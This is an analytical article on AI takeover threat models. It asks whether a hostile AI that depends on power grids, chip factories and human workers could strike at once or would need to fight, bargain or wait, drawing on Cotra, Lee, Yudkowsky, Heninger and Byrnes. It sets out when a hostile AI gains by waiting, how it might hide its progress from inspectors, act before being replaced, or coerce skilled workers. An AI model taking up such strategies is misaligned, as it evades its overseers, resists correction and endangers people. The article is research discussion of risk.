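# Whether an AI that depends on human industry could take over in one strike, or would have to fight or bargain

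## What AI needs from people, and the four ways it could act

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's will. Much of the writing about it concerns whether an AI could overpower humanity. A separate question is whether the AI could keep running afterwards. AI models run on chips in data centres, and people generate the electricity for those buildings, maintain their cooling, and build and run the factories that make the chips. A hostile AI might therefore be able to hurt people very badly and still be unable to run without them. Some writers hold that such an AI could nonetheless defeat humanity in one fast attack. Others think its dependence would push it into a long contest or a deal, or that it would wait for a better time to act.

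In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* and studies takeover risk, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" to mark the point at which AI stops depending on people. She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry and robots behind them, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers what people have built and handed over as well as what the AI can do, so an AI that could run a power station through robots does not count while human crews still run the power stations. Cotra thinks today's systems clearly lack the required abilities, and she expects a later period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are.

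The whole debate rests on the assumption that the AI is hostile and has long-term goals. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that dependence restrains an AI only if the AI cares about surviving to pursue something later. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power, though it might still do harm without regard to its own future, as some human killers do. Showing what a hostile AI could do is not evidence that anyone will build one.

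### What would stop, and when

AI needs electricity first, because everything else in a data centre runs on it. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 in 2030. The IEA puts the 2025 figure at about 1.5 per cent of world demand. A single large AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts. Most operators prefer to take this power from the public grid, which depends on plant operators, line crews and gas crews. Many of these workers cannot work from home, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *How power companies are keeping your lights on during the pandemic* (2020), when utilities were drawing up plans to run plants with skeleton crews.

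Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run without a crew. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* gives the most detailed estimate. It is a reply to a reader of the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, written by Una, who drew on long experience in power-plant control rooms. Coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas turbines can run unattended for days, but the pipelines that feed them would probably hold pressure for only one to three days. Nuclear plants might last from a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants days or weeks. The grid would fail before the plants that could run longest, because each plant that shuts down destabilises the rest. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours.

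That figure is rough, because the column dates from some time after the blackout of August 2003, when coal supplied about half of American electricity, and coal supplies far less now. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also gives 24 hours or less for fossil-fuel plants without a continuous fuel supply. If the operators stay and only the fuel supply stops, plants can run much longer. Coal plants have perhaps 45 to 60 days of coal on hand, by Una's reckoning, and nuclear plants can run for a year or more before they must refuel, so an AI could go weeks without coal miners but only hours without control-room staff.

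A data centre that loses grid power falls back on batteries and then on its own generators. *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports that most operators use diesel generators. The institute, which sets standards for data centres, requires at least 12 hours of stored fuel, the trade magazine Mission Critical reported. The American electrical code calls for 72 hours at designated critical sites, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Protecting standby generators for mission critical facilities*. Practical Engineering (2022) describes reserves that last beyond 24 to 48 hours. All of these reserves are meant to last until someone delivers more diesel. According to National Geographic, most generators probably would not run for more than a day or two with nobody to refill the tank and check the oil.

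An AI might be able to prepare its own power supply. Developers are already building gas-fired power on site, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of it may serve data centres by 2030. A data centre with its own gas plant can run without the grid, but it still needs gas from a pipeline. Solar panels with batteries are a better option. National Geographic suggested that an automated renewable microgrid could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. That claim was about a small community, which needs far less power than a 100-megawatt AI centre, but an AI content to keep only a few copies of itself (running instances of the model) going would not need 100 megawatts either. The estimate of a day or so therefore applies to today's machines without such preparation, and a patient AI could extend that time for a small part of them.

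Losing cooling disrupts a data centre faster than losing power. The IEA compares the heat from one advanced server rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, to that of 30 gas boilers. The Uptime Institute (2023) told operators that data centres can tolerate a cooling failure for minutes rather than seconds, but *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, from the consultancy Cundall, warns that the newest servers may slow down or shut off within moments. Cooling also depends on routine maintenance. In late 2025 staff and contractors at a data centre near Chicago failed to follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, and the markets that CME Group runs from the building went down for more than ten hours, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Overheated servers usually switch themselves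 off before they suffer damage, so an outage of this kind is temporary if someone is there to restore the cooling.

Spare parts run short over months. IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping models running when hardware breaks. If every such failure removed a machine for good, between 54 and 78 per cent of the machines would remain after one year and between 16 and 48 per cent after three. Real losses would be slower, since some faults need no new part and software can shift work to healthy machines. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on a large American research system and projected that bigger installations would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to keep working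 through failures of their GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. But that much spare capacity is enough only while technicians keep returning repaired machines to service. Beyond the chips, the Uptime Institute found that cooling units have been slow to replace, and the IEA reports strained supplies of gas turbines and a reliance on a few producers, notably in China, for inputs to other electrical equipment.

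AI chips last for years, though estimates differ on how many. AI Impacts puts a GPU's lifespan at five to seven years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the widely repeated claim of three years at most to one anonymous remark. It cites the Titan supercomputer, where over 95 per cent of the best-cooled GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival in that group ranged from above 90 per cent in the coolest positions to a little over 60 per cent in the warmest. Shorter figures usually describe economic life. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* estimates that a chip stays competitive at the frontier for one or two years, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, although companies write chips off over five or six. For an AI cut off from new chips, only physical lifespan would matter. It could probably keep a shrinking fleet going for most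 of a decade if power, cooling and repairs continued.

New chips come from very few places. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In 2025 it took 69.9 per cent, and Samsung, its nearest rival, took 7.2 per cent, according to Chang and Huang's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). These shares include old and simple chips, and they depend on how analysts define the market. Counterpoint Research, which counts a market nearly twice as large, gives TSMC 38 per cent. Production of the advanced chips that AI needs is more concentrated. No other contract chipmaker makes them in competitive volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*.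 BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US* puts Taiwan's share of high-end chipmaking above 90 per cent, so a war or a general strike there would cut off most of the supply.

Replacing that capacity would take longest of all. *The Silicon Leash*, by the pseudonymous blogger dnhkng, estimates that a leading chip factory costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The factory needs lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Workers also need tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. TSMC sent engineers for its Arizona factory to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training. Samsung buys the same ASML machines but has struggled to match TSMC's yields, the share of chips that come out usable. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's yield on one advanced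 process was 30 to 40 per cent during much of 2025. dnhkng concludes that even a superhuman AI would need human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years. The evidence for slowness is good, but it comes from people learning from people, so it is a weaker guide to an AI that could watch every machine in a working factory at once. An AI that took over the existing factories intact would also have no urgent need of new ones.

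### Strike, campaign, bargain or wait

A hostile AI that depends on human industry could act in four ways. A strike is a single, fast attack meant to end human resistance before people can respond. A campaign is a contest lasting months or years in which both sides can adapt and either can lose. A bargain is an arrangement, reached by threats, payments or promises, that both sides prefer to open conflict. The AI could also wait, behaving acceptably or hiding until it no longer needs people, and then choose among the other three.

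Dependence on human industry affects each of these options. A strike that shuts down the power grid also shuts down the AI, unless it has arranged its own supply. In a campaign, the AI has to fight while its stock of working machines shrinks, and people can attack power lines and chip factories. In a bargain, the dependence gives people leverage because they can sell or withhold their labour. Waiting lets the AI act after it no longer needs human industry.

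An AI that needs people would have to fight or bargain only if something prevented it from waiting. The blogger dnhkng argues for a bargain because neither side can safely turn on the other. This dependence makes wrecking human industry a mistake today, but it does not force the AI to make any move today. Suppose an AI cares about eventual control and not about the date. Let *p* be its chance of lasting control if it acts now by the best available means, *s* its chance of reaching self-sufficiency without people catching, retraining or replacing it, and *w* its chance of winning from there. It does better to wait whenever *s* × *w* is greater than *p*. If *s* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.8, acting now would have to offer better than a 40 per cent chance. If its developer is about to replace it with a newer model that has different aims, *s* may be nearer 0.05, and then even a 10 per cent chance from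 acting now is better than waiting. A bargain can be compared in the same way by counting a secure share of what the AI wants as a fraction of the whole.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how easily people could stop an AI from becoming self-sufficient. AI Impacts argues that an AI rehearsing for independence would be conspicuous, because chipmaking or running a power grid is much harder to conceal than a motive. That seems right for an AI working in secret, but the argument is weaker if companies do the work openly for ordinary commercial reasons, as Cotra expects. She thinks that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate, with a lag of no more than a couple of years. She considers a self-sufficient AI population possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. On her forecast, a patient AI might have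 little to do except avoid suspicion, though on dnhkng's it would have to do so for ten or twenty years, through many generations of newer models.

### Killing everyone, ruling people, and disabling resistance

Arguments about dependence often conflate takeover with extinction. Dependence bears most directly on extinction. Cotra notes that an AI would need to be self-sufficient before the last person died, or it would not survive either. This is the basis for the claim that an early attempt would be suicide.

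An AI would not need such independence to rule over living people. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and human rulers have always depended on the labour of those they ruled. But this dependence gives the subjects some leverage. Workers can sabotage a machine or do a delicate job badly, and an overseer may not be able to tell. In chipmaking, where so much of the skill is unwritten, dnhkng considers this close to decisive. AI Impacts is more cautious. It says an AI might coerce or persuade everyone with the relevant skills until it had learned them itself, but these people live in many countries, and all of them would be far harder to win over than a small group the AI had picked.

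Disabling human resistance lies between the two. An AI might break governments, armies and the means people use to organise while leaving most of them alive. A dependent AI could most plausibly attempt a strike this way, but it would struggle to choose targets, because the networks that let people resist also carry fuel orders, repair requests and shipments of parts. The attack would have to leave the right workers alive, in place and willing to work, and writers disagree about how many workers that is. The AI would also have little time. Una estimates that if it seized power and frightened the grid operators out of their control rooms, it would be running on stored diesel by the next day.

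## Cotra and Lee on how many people AI still needs

In 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how long AI will go on needing human workers. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. His median is 50 years, and he leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

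Cotra and Lee disagree less about software than about robots. Lee had written beforehand that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects it to have too few robot bodies to use them. Cotra expects the bodies to follow quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI and other global risks, she said that by the early 2030s AI will probably beat the best human experts at any task that can be done remotely on a computer. Such AI could use human labour to build robots for itself. She thought those robots might be running the chip factories, repairing them and gathering the raw materials within a year or two.

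In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines in a sector can first produce anything at all without people. No major sector has reached it. If nobody could do farm work, for example, every tractor would stand idle and the harvest would fall by 100 per cent. A sector would still count as adequate if losing its workers cut output by 99 per cent, and a barely self-sufficient AI would need only that level of automation in the industries that make and power its chips. Cotra warns that people will not easily notice when AI research reaches adequacy, since nobody hands over work to machines that can only just do it. The same is probably true of power stations and chip factories.

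Lee expects robots to spread slowly because earlier ones did. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which carried lunch across campus and worked well. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee does not know exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repair work, human labour and thin profits. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, yet the company still needs years to spread them. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired machines. These cases are good evidence that a working robot can take a long time to spread, but delivering lunch earns far less than making AI chips, so the delay would probably be shorter where investors have a strong reason to pay for speed.

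### Hands, wear and repair

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots could do most manual work, even with a perfect mind controlling them. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it is hard because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many directions. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have sensors that can adequately record what a hand feels, so they lack the data to train robots.

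Collier also gave the usual reply that a robot need not copy the hand. Self-driving cars add lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes, and a robot might likewise add infrared to a pressure sensor. Cotra suspects that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, with bigger knobs for instance. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, give this view some support by noting that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Hands therefore look like the weaker part of Lee's case.

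Lee's argument that robots wear out quickly is harder to answer. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Cotra asked whether we could extrapolate a trend of production doubling every year once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but he does not think reliability improves predictably. Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

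Whether unreliable robots would be good enough depends on how much work they take to repair. Suppose a robot works around the clock for a week, or 168 hours, and then breaks. If another robot can fix it in eight hours, the fleet spends about 5 per cent of its labour on repairs. If the job takes 80 hours, the fleet spends nearly half, not counting the work of making spare parts. A hostile AI could put up with repair costs that would bankrupt a company, but it could not run a fleet that needed more maintenance work than it could do. Lee accepts that frequent breakdowns would matter little if an AI needed only a thousand robots, since it could keep replacing them, but he thinks it would need vastly more.

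### Robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots has risen quickly since 2025, although analysts disagree about the totals. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 in 2025, while the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped, according to Fortune (2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (4 December 2026).

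Few of these machines do the kind of work an AI would need. More than 60 per cent of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. IT之家 reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian report on industry data.

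Evidence on reliability is thinner, because shipment counts do not show how long a robot runs between repairs. Shops that use robots day and night are finding faults that laboratory tests miss, according to IT之家. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. It told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*) that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it over the long term are separate challenges.

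Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That rise has begun, which somewhat supports Cotra, but less than it seems to because, as Denain and Rivière note, the growth starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Parts could also become scarce. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gear units, called reducers, at its joints, and the world now makes enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable reducer goes to them. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. Suppliers can expand, but half a million robots a year is still far from the 100 million Lee has in mind.

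### The last 1 per cent of the work

Lee thinks companies will mostly keep buying specialised robots. For most tasks, a machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90 per cent of the job if a person brings it parts. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job this way, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand the whole system.

Factories today look much as he describes. About 5 million industrial robots were working in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The federation expects yearly installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). Manufacturers in Western Europe had 267 robots for every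 10,000 employees in 2024, or one for about 37 people, compared with one for 49 in North America and one for 76 in Asia, according to IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). Toyota's plan for 400,000 robots from 2028 largely fits this pattern, since most of them would be conventional machines, some replacing older equipment, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026).

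If companies automate 99 per cent of the work and then expand output a hundredfold, they need as many people as before. The number of workers could stay level for years while the factories looked almost empty. But a hostile AI would not have to keep up that output. If an industry needs 50 million people and automation removes 99 per cent of the work, an AI content with the original output would need 500,000. Lee's point helps explain why companies might keep hiring, but it is weaker evidence of how many people an AI would need at a minimum.

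Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rest. She compares physical work with mental work, where engineers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, using a separate method for each. Coding, conversation and essay writing later arrived at around the same time because developers trained models on a very broad mix of material. She thinks mining, maintenance and building power stations will follow the same course. Collier objected that chipmaking rests on thousands of components whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra had already suggested in her January essay that AI companies can buy up or take over the slower parts of the supply chain. That seems workable for a gearbox supplier, but less so for every mine and shipping line it depends on.

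The leftover tasks are also spread around the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. If an AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, Lee argues, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 per cent of the job that the robot cannot, so an AI could not gather all these workers in one town. The environmental group Globaia has mapped the physical supply chain behind AI in an atlas covering 109 stages and nearly 400 sites in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Lee's argument does rely on the needs of a whole modern civilisation, and an AI could do without much of that, such as fibre cables to people's homes. How much is unclear, because Collier is right that the industries behind chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy.

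### What chip workers know

Lee's other main objection concerns tacit knowledge. He thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. The long training that TSMC gave its Arizona engineers suggests he is right that such knowledge is hard to pass on.

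Cotra replies that companies might train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She also suggests that AI might learn well enough not to need the workers. It could study the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether automation would pay as well as Cotra assumes. Replacing a chip factory's staff would save their salaries, but the machines might not run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that new factories would be valuable but suggested that the shortage of experts might be what prevents them. If so, the experts' tacit knowledge is worth a great deal to anyone who can capture it, which strengthens Cotra's first reply, though Lee meant the point as a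 doubt.

Some manufacturers are already trying to capture workers' skills in robots. Blake (2026) reports in *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* that Toyota workers are teaching a humanoid called ELEY what the company calls *takumi*, or master craftsmanship. After about 1,500 training rounds over two weeks, ELEY could fold T-shirts almost perfectly, which is a much simpler task than adjusting a lithography machine.

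Lee's thought experiment is strongest against an AI that kills or drives away the experts before learning from them, and much weaker against one that has spent ten years in the factories as an assistant. Even that AI would have trouble learning by trial and error, because it would have to experiment on expensive machines that it could not yet replace.

### Routes that skip the robots

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoid robots. A very intelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in biological research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She claims only that nobody can confidently give this a very low probability. Lee replies that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. He thinks copying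 what living bodies do might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop, though he agrees that enough clever AI would probably find a way eventually. They disagree about how far intelligence can shorten laboratory work, and neither has much evidence on that.

Yamakawa (2024) gives a much longer forecast in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. He listed 21 technologies that an AI would need to maintain itself and had several language models rate how hard each would be, with and without human help. He concluded that complete independence could take more than a century, and that human help could shorten this considerably. The estimate of a century deserves little weight because it rests on the models' ratings and not on any study of the industries involved. His point about human help is more useful, and Cotra makes the same assumption when she has people build the first robots.

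### People in place of robots

An AI that lacks good robots could use people to do its physical work. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras and earpieces while the AI watches and tells them what to do. They would need no special training, because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He does not think the workers would put up with it, and hopes they would not.

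This arrangement would change who has leverage over the AI. Workers who only follow instructions through an earpiece are easy to replace, so they would have less bargaining power than an engineer who alone knows how to keep a machine running. The AI would therefore care about how many people it could choose from as well as how many it needed. But spoken instructions cannot give a beginner steady hands or a feel for a machine that is about to fail, so some skilled workers would keep their leverage longer than the rest.

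Cotra suggested that a thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did nearly all the physical work and people filled the remaining gaps. Lee said it would take far more, probably tens of millions, though later in the conversation he was unsure whether the figure was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. Lee was talking about a future society that an AI already runs, so the two figures agree only by coincidence.

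Nobody has yet worked out how many people AI really needs. Cotra wants someone to map all of AI production, record which tasks people do and which machines do, and track how the number of essential people changes over time. Globaia's atlas would be a place to start, but a researcher would still have to find out how many people work at each stage and how many of them the AI could do without. The researcher would also have to decide what goal to assume for the AI. A self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense needs quartz mines and chip factories, but an AI whose only goal was to last as long as its present chips would need neither. Cotra suggests it could also compress itself into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same hardware.

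### Fifty million, a hundred thousand, a thousand

If an AI needs 50 million people, which is in line with Cotra's guess for today, it needs about one person in 160. It would also have to keep alive the workers' families and the farmers, doctors and teachers who support them, unless the 50 million already includes these people. Since the workers are spread through the world's mines, ports, power stations and factories, the AI would in practice have to preserve most of the world economy.

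Most of these people would go on working for wages as they do now, so the AI would not have to win them over one by one. Many might never learn that an AI had gained control of their employer. If the takeover became public, however, a small minority could do great damage by refusing to cooperate, such as the control-room staff of one large grid, the engineers of one chipmaker, or the government of a country that controls a critical stage of production. Skilled workers are hard to replace at short notice even when nobody is on strike. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that a shortage of skilled labour near large AI sites could delay construction and leave investments idle.

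If the AI needed only 100,000 people, or one in 80,000, a single captured or cooperative government could supply this small city's worth of workers and force them to obey. Threats against the workers' families might also work, but would give the workers a motive for sabotage. If Lee is right that the tasks are scattered, the government would also have to hold mines and factories abroad and keep ships moving between them. Spreading 100,000 people evenly over the sites in Globaia's atlas would put about 250 at each. Any human guards would add to the total. At each site, the few dozen workers whose skills the AI had not yet learned would have the most power to refuse.

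Cotra says that takeover becomes more practical once an AI needs only a thousand people, or one in eight million. An AI that needed only thousands or hundreds of people could keep them in one place. It could coerce them, or it might find enough volunteers who would join for money, out of fear or because they believed in its cause. Almost everyone else would lose the power to stop it by refusing to work.

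But a thousand people could keep only about 240 jobs staffed day and night, because each job takes about four people on 40-hour weeks. Globaia's atlas has more sites than that. Lee's doubts are strongest here. A thousand people would be enough only if robots already ran most sites with nobody present, and an AI with robots that good would be close to self-sufficient anyway.

Killing everyone else would also give the remaining workers more power. While billions of people are alive, an AI can replace a worker who refuses, falls ill or dies. If it keeps only the thousand it needs, it cannot replace any of them, and even a few dozen could halt part of its industry. The AI would be safer keeping a large reserve, and over several decades it would need children and people to raise them. It could avoid most of these problems if it needed human workers only briefly. Cotra estimates that very capable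 AI could go from human labour to its own robots in a year or two, in which case a thousand people might have to cooperate for only that long.

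## Killing everyone at once, and the objection that it is suicide

The best-known picture of a strike comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an AI far better than people at nearly everything (a superintelligence) would probably kill us all. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for that view, he wrote that losing a conflict with such an AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead "within the same second". Against people who thought humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence, he argued that events might move too fast for anyone to react, and that nobody would be left to learn from the failure and try again, as engineers usually do.

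This scenario assumes advanced nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI uses the internet and an unwitting human helper to obtain microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. The machines spread around the world and kill everyone at a preset time. He calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better, so showing that his example would fail does not refute his general claim.

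The example does matter for the question of dependence, however, because Yudkowsky uses it to support the claim that a powerful enough AI could easily build up capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". If machines that grow from sunlight and air could replace power stations and chip factories, the AI would no longer depend on people when it struck. We can learn little from his example about an AI that lacks this technology. He also describes how the machines would kill people but not how they would keep the AI's computers running afterwards.

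Nobody knows whether such machines are possible on the timescale Yudkowsky has in mind. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a good reason to avoid confident claims about what AI will never do, but predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a machine that copies itself in the open air.

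### The suicide objection

Jeffrey Heninger set out the opposing case for AI Impacts (2023) in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, which appeared between April and June of that year. TAI stands for transformative AI. Heninger starts from the fact that both sides can lose a conflict, so a way for humanity to lose is not automatically a way for the AI to win. His argument concerns a world much like today's:

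1. The AI has long-term goals, and it needs to survive to pursue them.
2. To survive, it needs electricity, replacement parts and eventually new chips.
3. People now do essential work at many stages of supplying these things, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in their heads.
4. The AI has not shown that it can do all of this work itself.
5. If it killed everyone, the work would stop.
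6. Killing everyone would therefore put its own survival, and its goals, at serious risk.

Heninger claims only that suddenly killing everyone would be a gamble for the AI, and so a poor way to gain lasting power, not that the AI would certainly die. The argument also leaves open whether the AI could rule people or kill most of them.

### Skills, rehearsals and captives

Heninger accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself. But it could not be confident of this without trying, so it would be staking its future on skills it had never used. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the AI would still need to know how to use them. Most people's hands are physically capable of making chips, but most people don't know how to make them.

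Yudkowsky would expect the AI to need much less practice than people do. *AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, a program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games perfectly. Nobody has a perfect simulation of a chip factory, so the AI would have to make at least some of its mistakes on real equipment. One reader of Heninger's post doubted that any human know-how would be beyond an AI that could see and handle objects as well as people did and knew that people had once had that know-how. I find that plausible given enough time, but the AI would have to learn before its existing machines failed.

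The AI could also test its skills before attacking. Heninger replies that people would notice a rehearsal of chipmaking much more easily than a hidden motive. People might even propose the test themselves, for instance by asking the AI to design von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. Heninger thinks this request would be obviously dangerous.

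This is his best reply, though it is weaker if many companies automate the work openly. One copy of the AI might help run a gas plant while others repair warehouse robots or tune machines in a chip factory, and each job would look like ordinary automation. Inspectors could see all of it and still not know that the AI was close to surviving without people. They would need to track what the separate projects add up to, much as Cotra proposes.

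Perhaps the AI could enslave the skilled workers, or persuade them to help until it had learned what they know. Heninger replies that such a scattered group would be hard to win over, and that its members may also differ in their politics. The reader of Heninger's post who thought an AI could recover any human know-how still expected that the route to self-sufficiency taking the least time and fewest resources would involve keeping some people alive, possibly for several generations. If so, the suicide objection succeeds against the original scenario, because the AI would keep its engineers alive instead of killing everyone at once.

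Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger replies that it would then have less reason to kill everyone, though he admits that murder-suicide remains possible.

An accident is also possible. One reader compared the danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. An AI might be strong enough to seize a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, yet too foolish to foresee that nobody would be left to maintain them. Heninger's argument assumes that the AI understands its own interests, so it doesn't rule out this case. Today's AI systems are very good at some tasks and make strange mistakes at others, which makes the case hard to dismiss.

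Even an AI that cares about its future might accept some risk of destroying itself. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would have a reason not to leave humanity unchecked, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. The AI could deal with this threat by controlling the chip supply, without killing anyone, but if it were unable to do that, every month it waited would also be risky.

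A commenter on the AI Impacts post asks how long the AI would need people. The commenter agrees that the answer is more than zero days, but thinks Heninger missed some obvious partial solutions because he never put himself in the AI's position and tried to solve its problems.

### Byrnes's scavenging robots

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says one answer to the suicide objection is for the AI to gain power first, let the world build more chips and robots for a few decades, and only then kill people. But he believes AI could wipe out humanity and rebuild by itself "after very little prep work".

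Byrnes has illustrated this with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel, and it controls two robots remotely. The AI can run another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and it gains labour whenever they build another robot from salvaged parts. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he cites reports of GPUs lasting for decades. The AI could find usable GPUs in ordinary houses, and he thinks it could get hundreds of millions more from large data centres. If one robot broke, another could repair it.

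The AI would still need to make new chips eventually. Byrnes accepts that this would take a long while, but with everyone dead, the AI would have no deadline except the lifespan of its equipment. He also thinks it could use a much simpler supply chain than ours, which companies have designed to keep costs down. For example, electron-beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with a beam of electrons, can produce finer detail than the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML makes, and Byrnes considers the equipment far easier to build. It is very slow, so no company would fill a square kilometre with millions of these machines, but an AI with no competitors might.

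A critic answered that the robots, panels and chips all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Generators would break down and the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without power to build anything. The critic thought killing people would be easier than automating enough of the economy to no longer need them, which would take significant time even with new technology. The critic guessed that an AI that wrecked civilisation first might need 300 to 3,000 years or more to recover, because it would have little computing power and people have already used up the resources that are easiest to extract.

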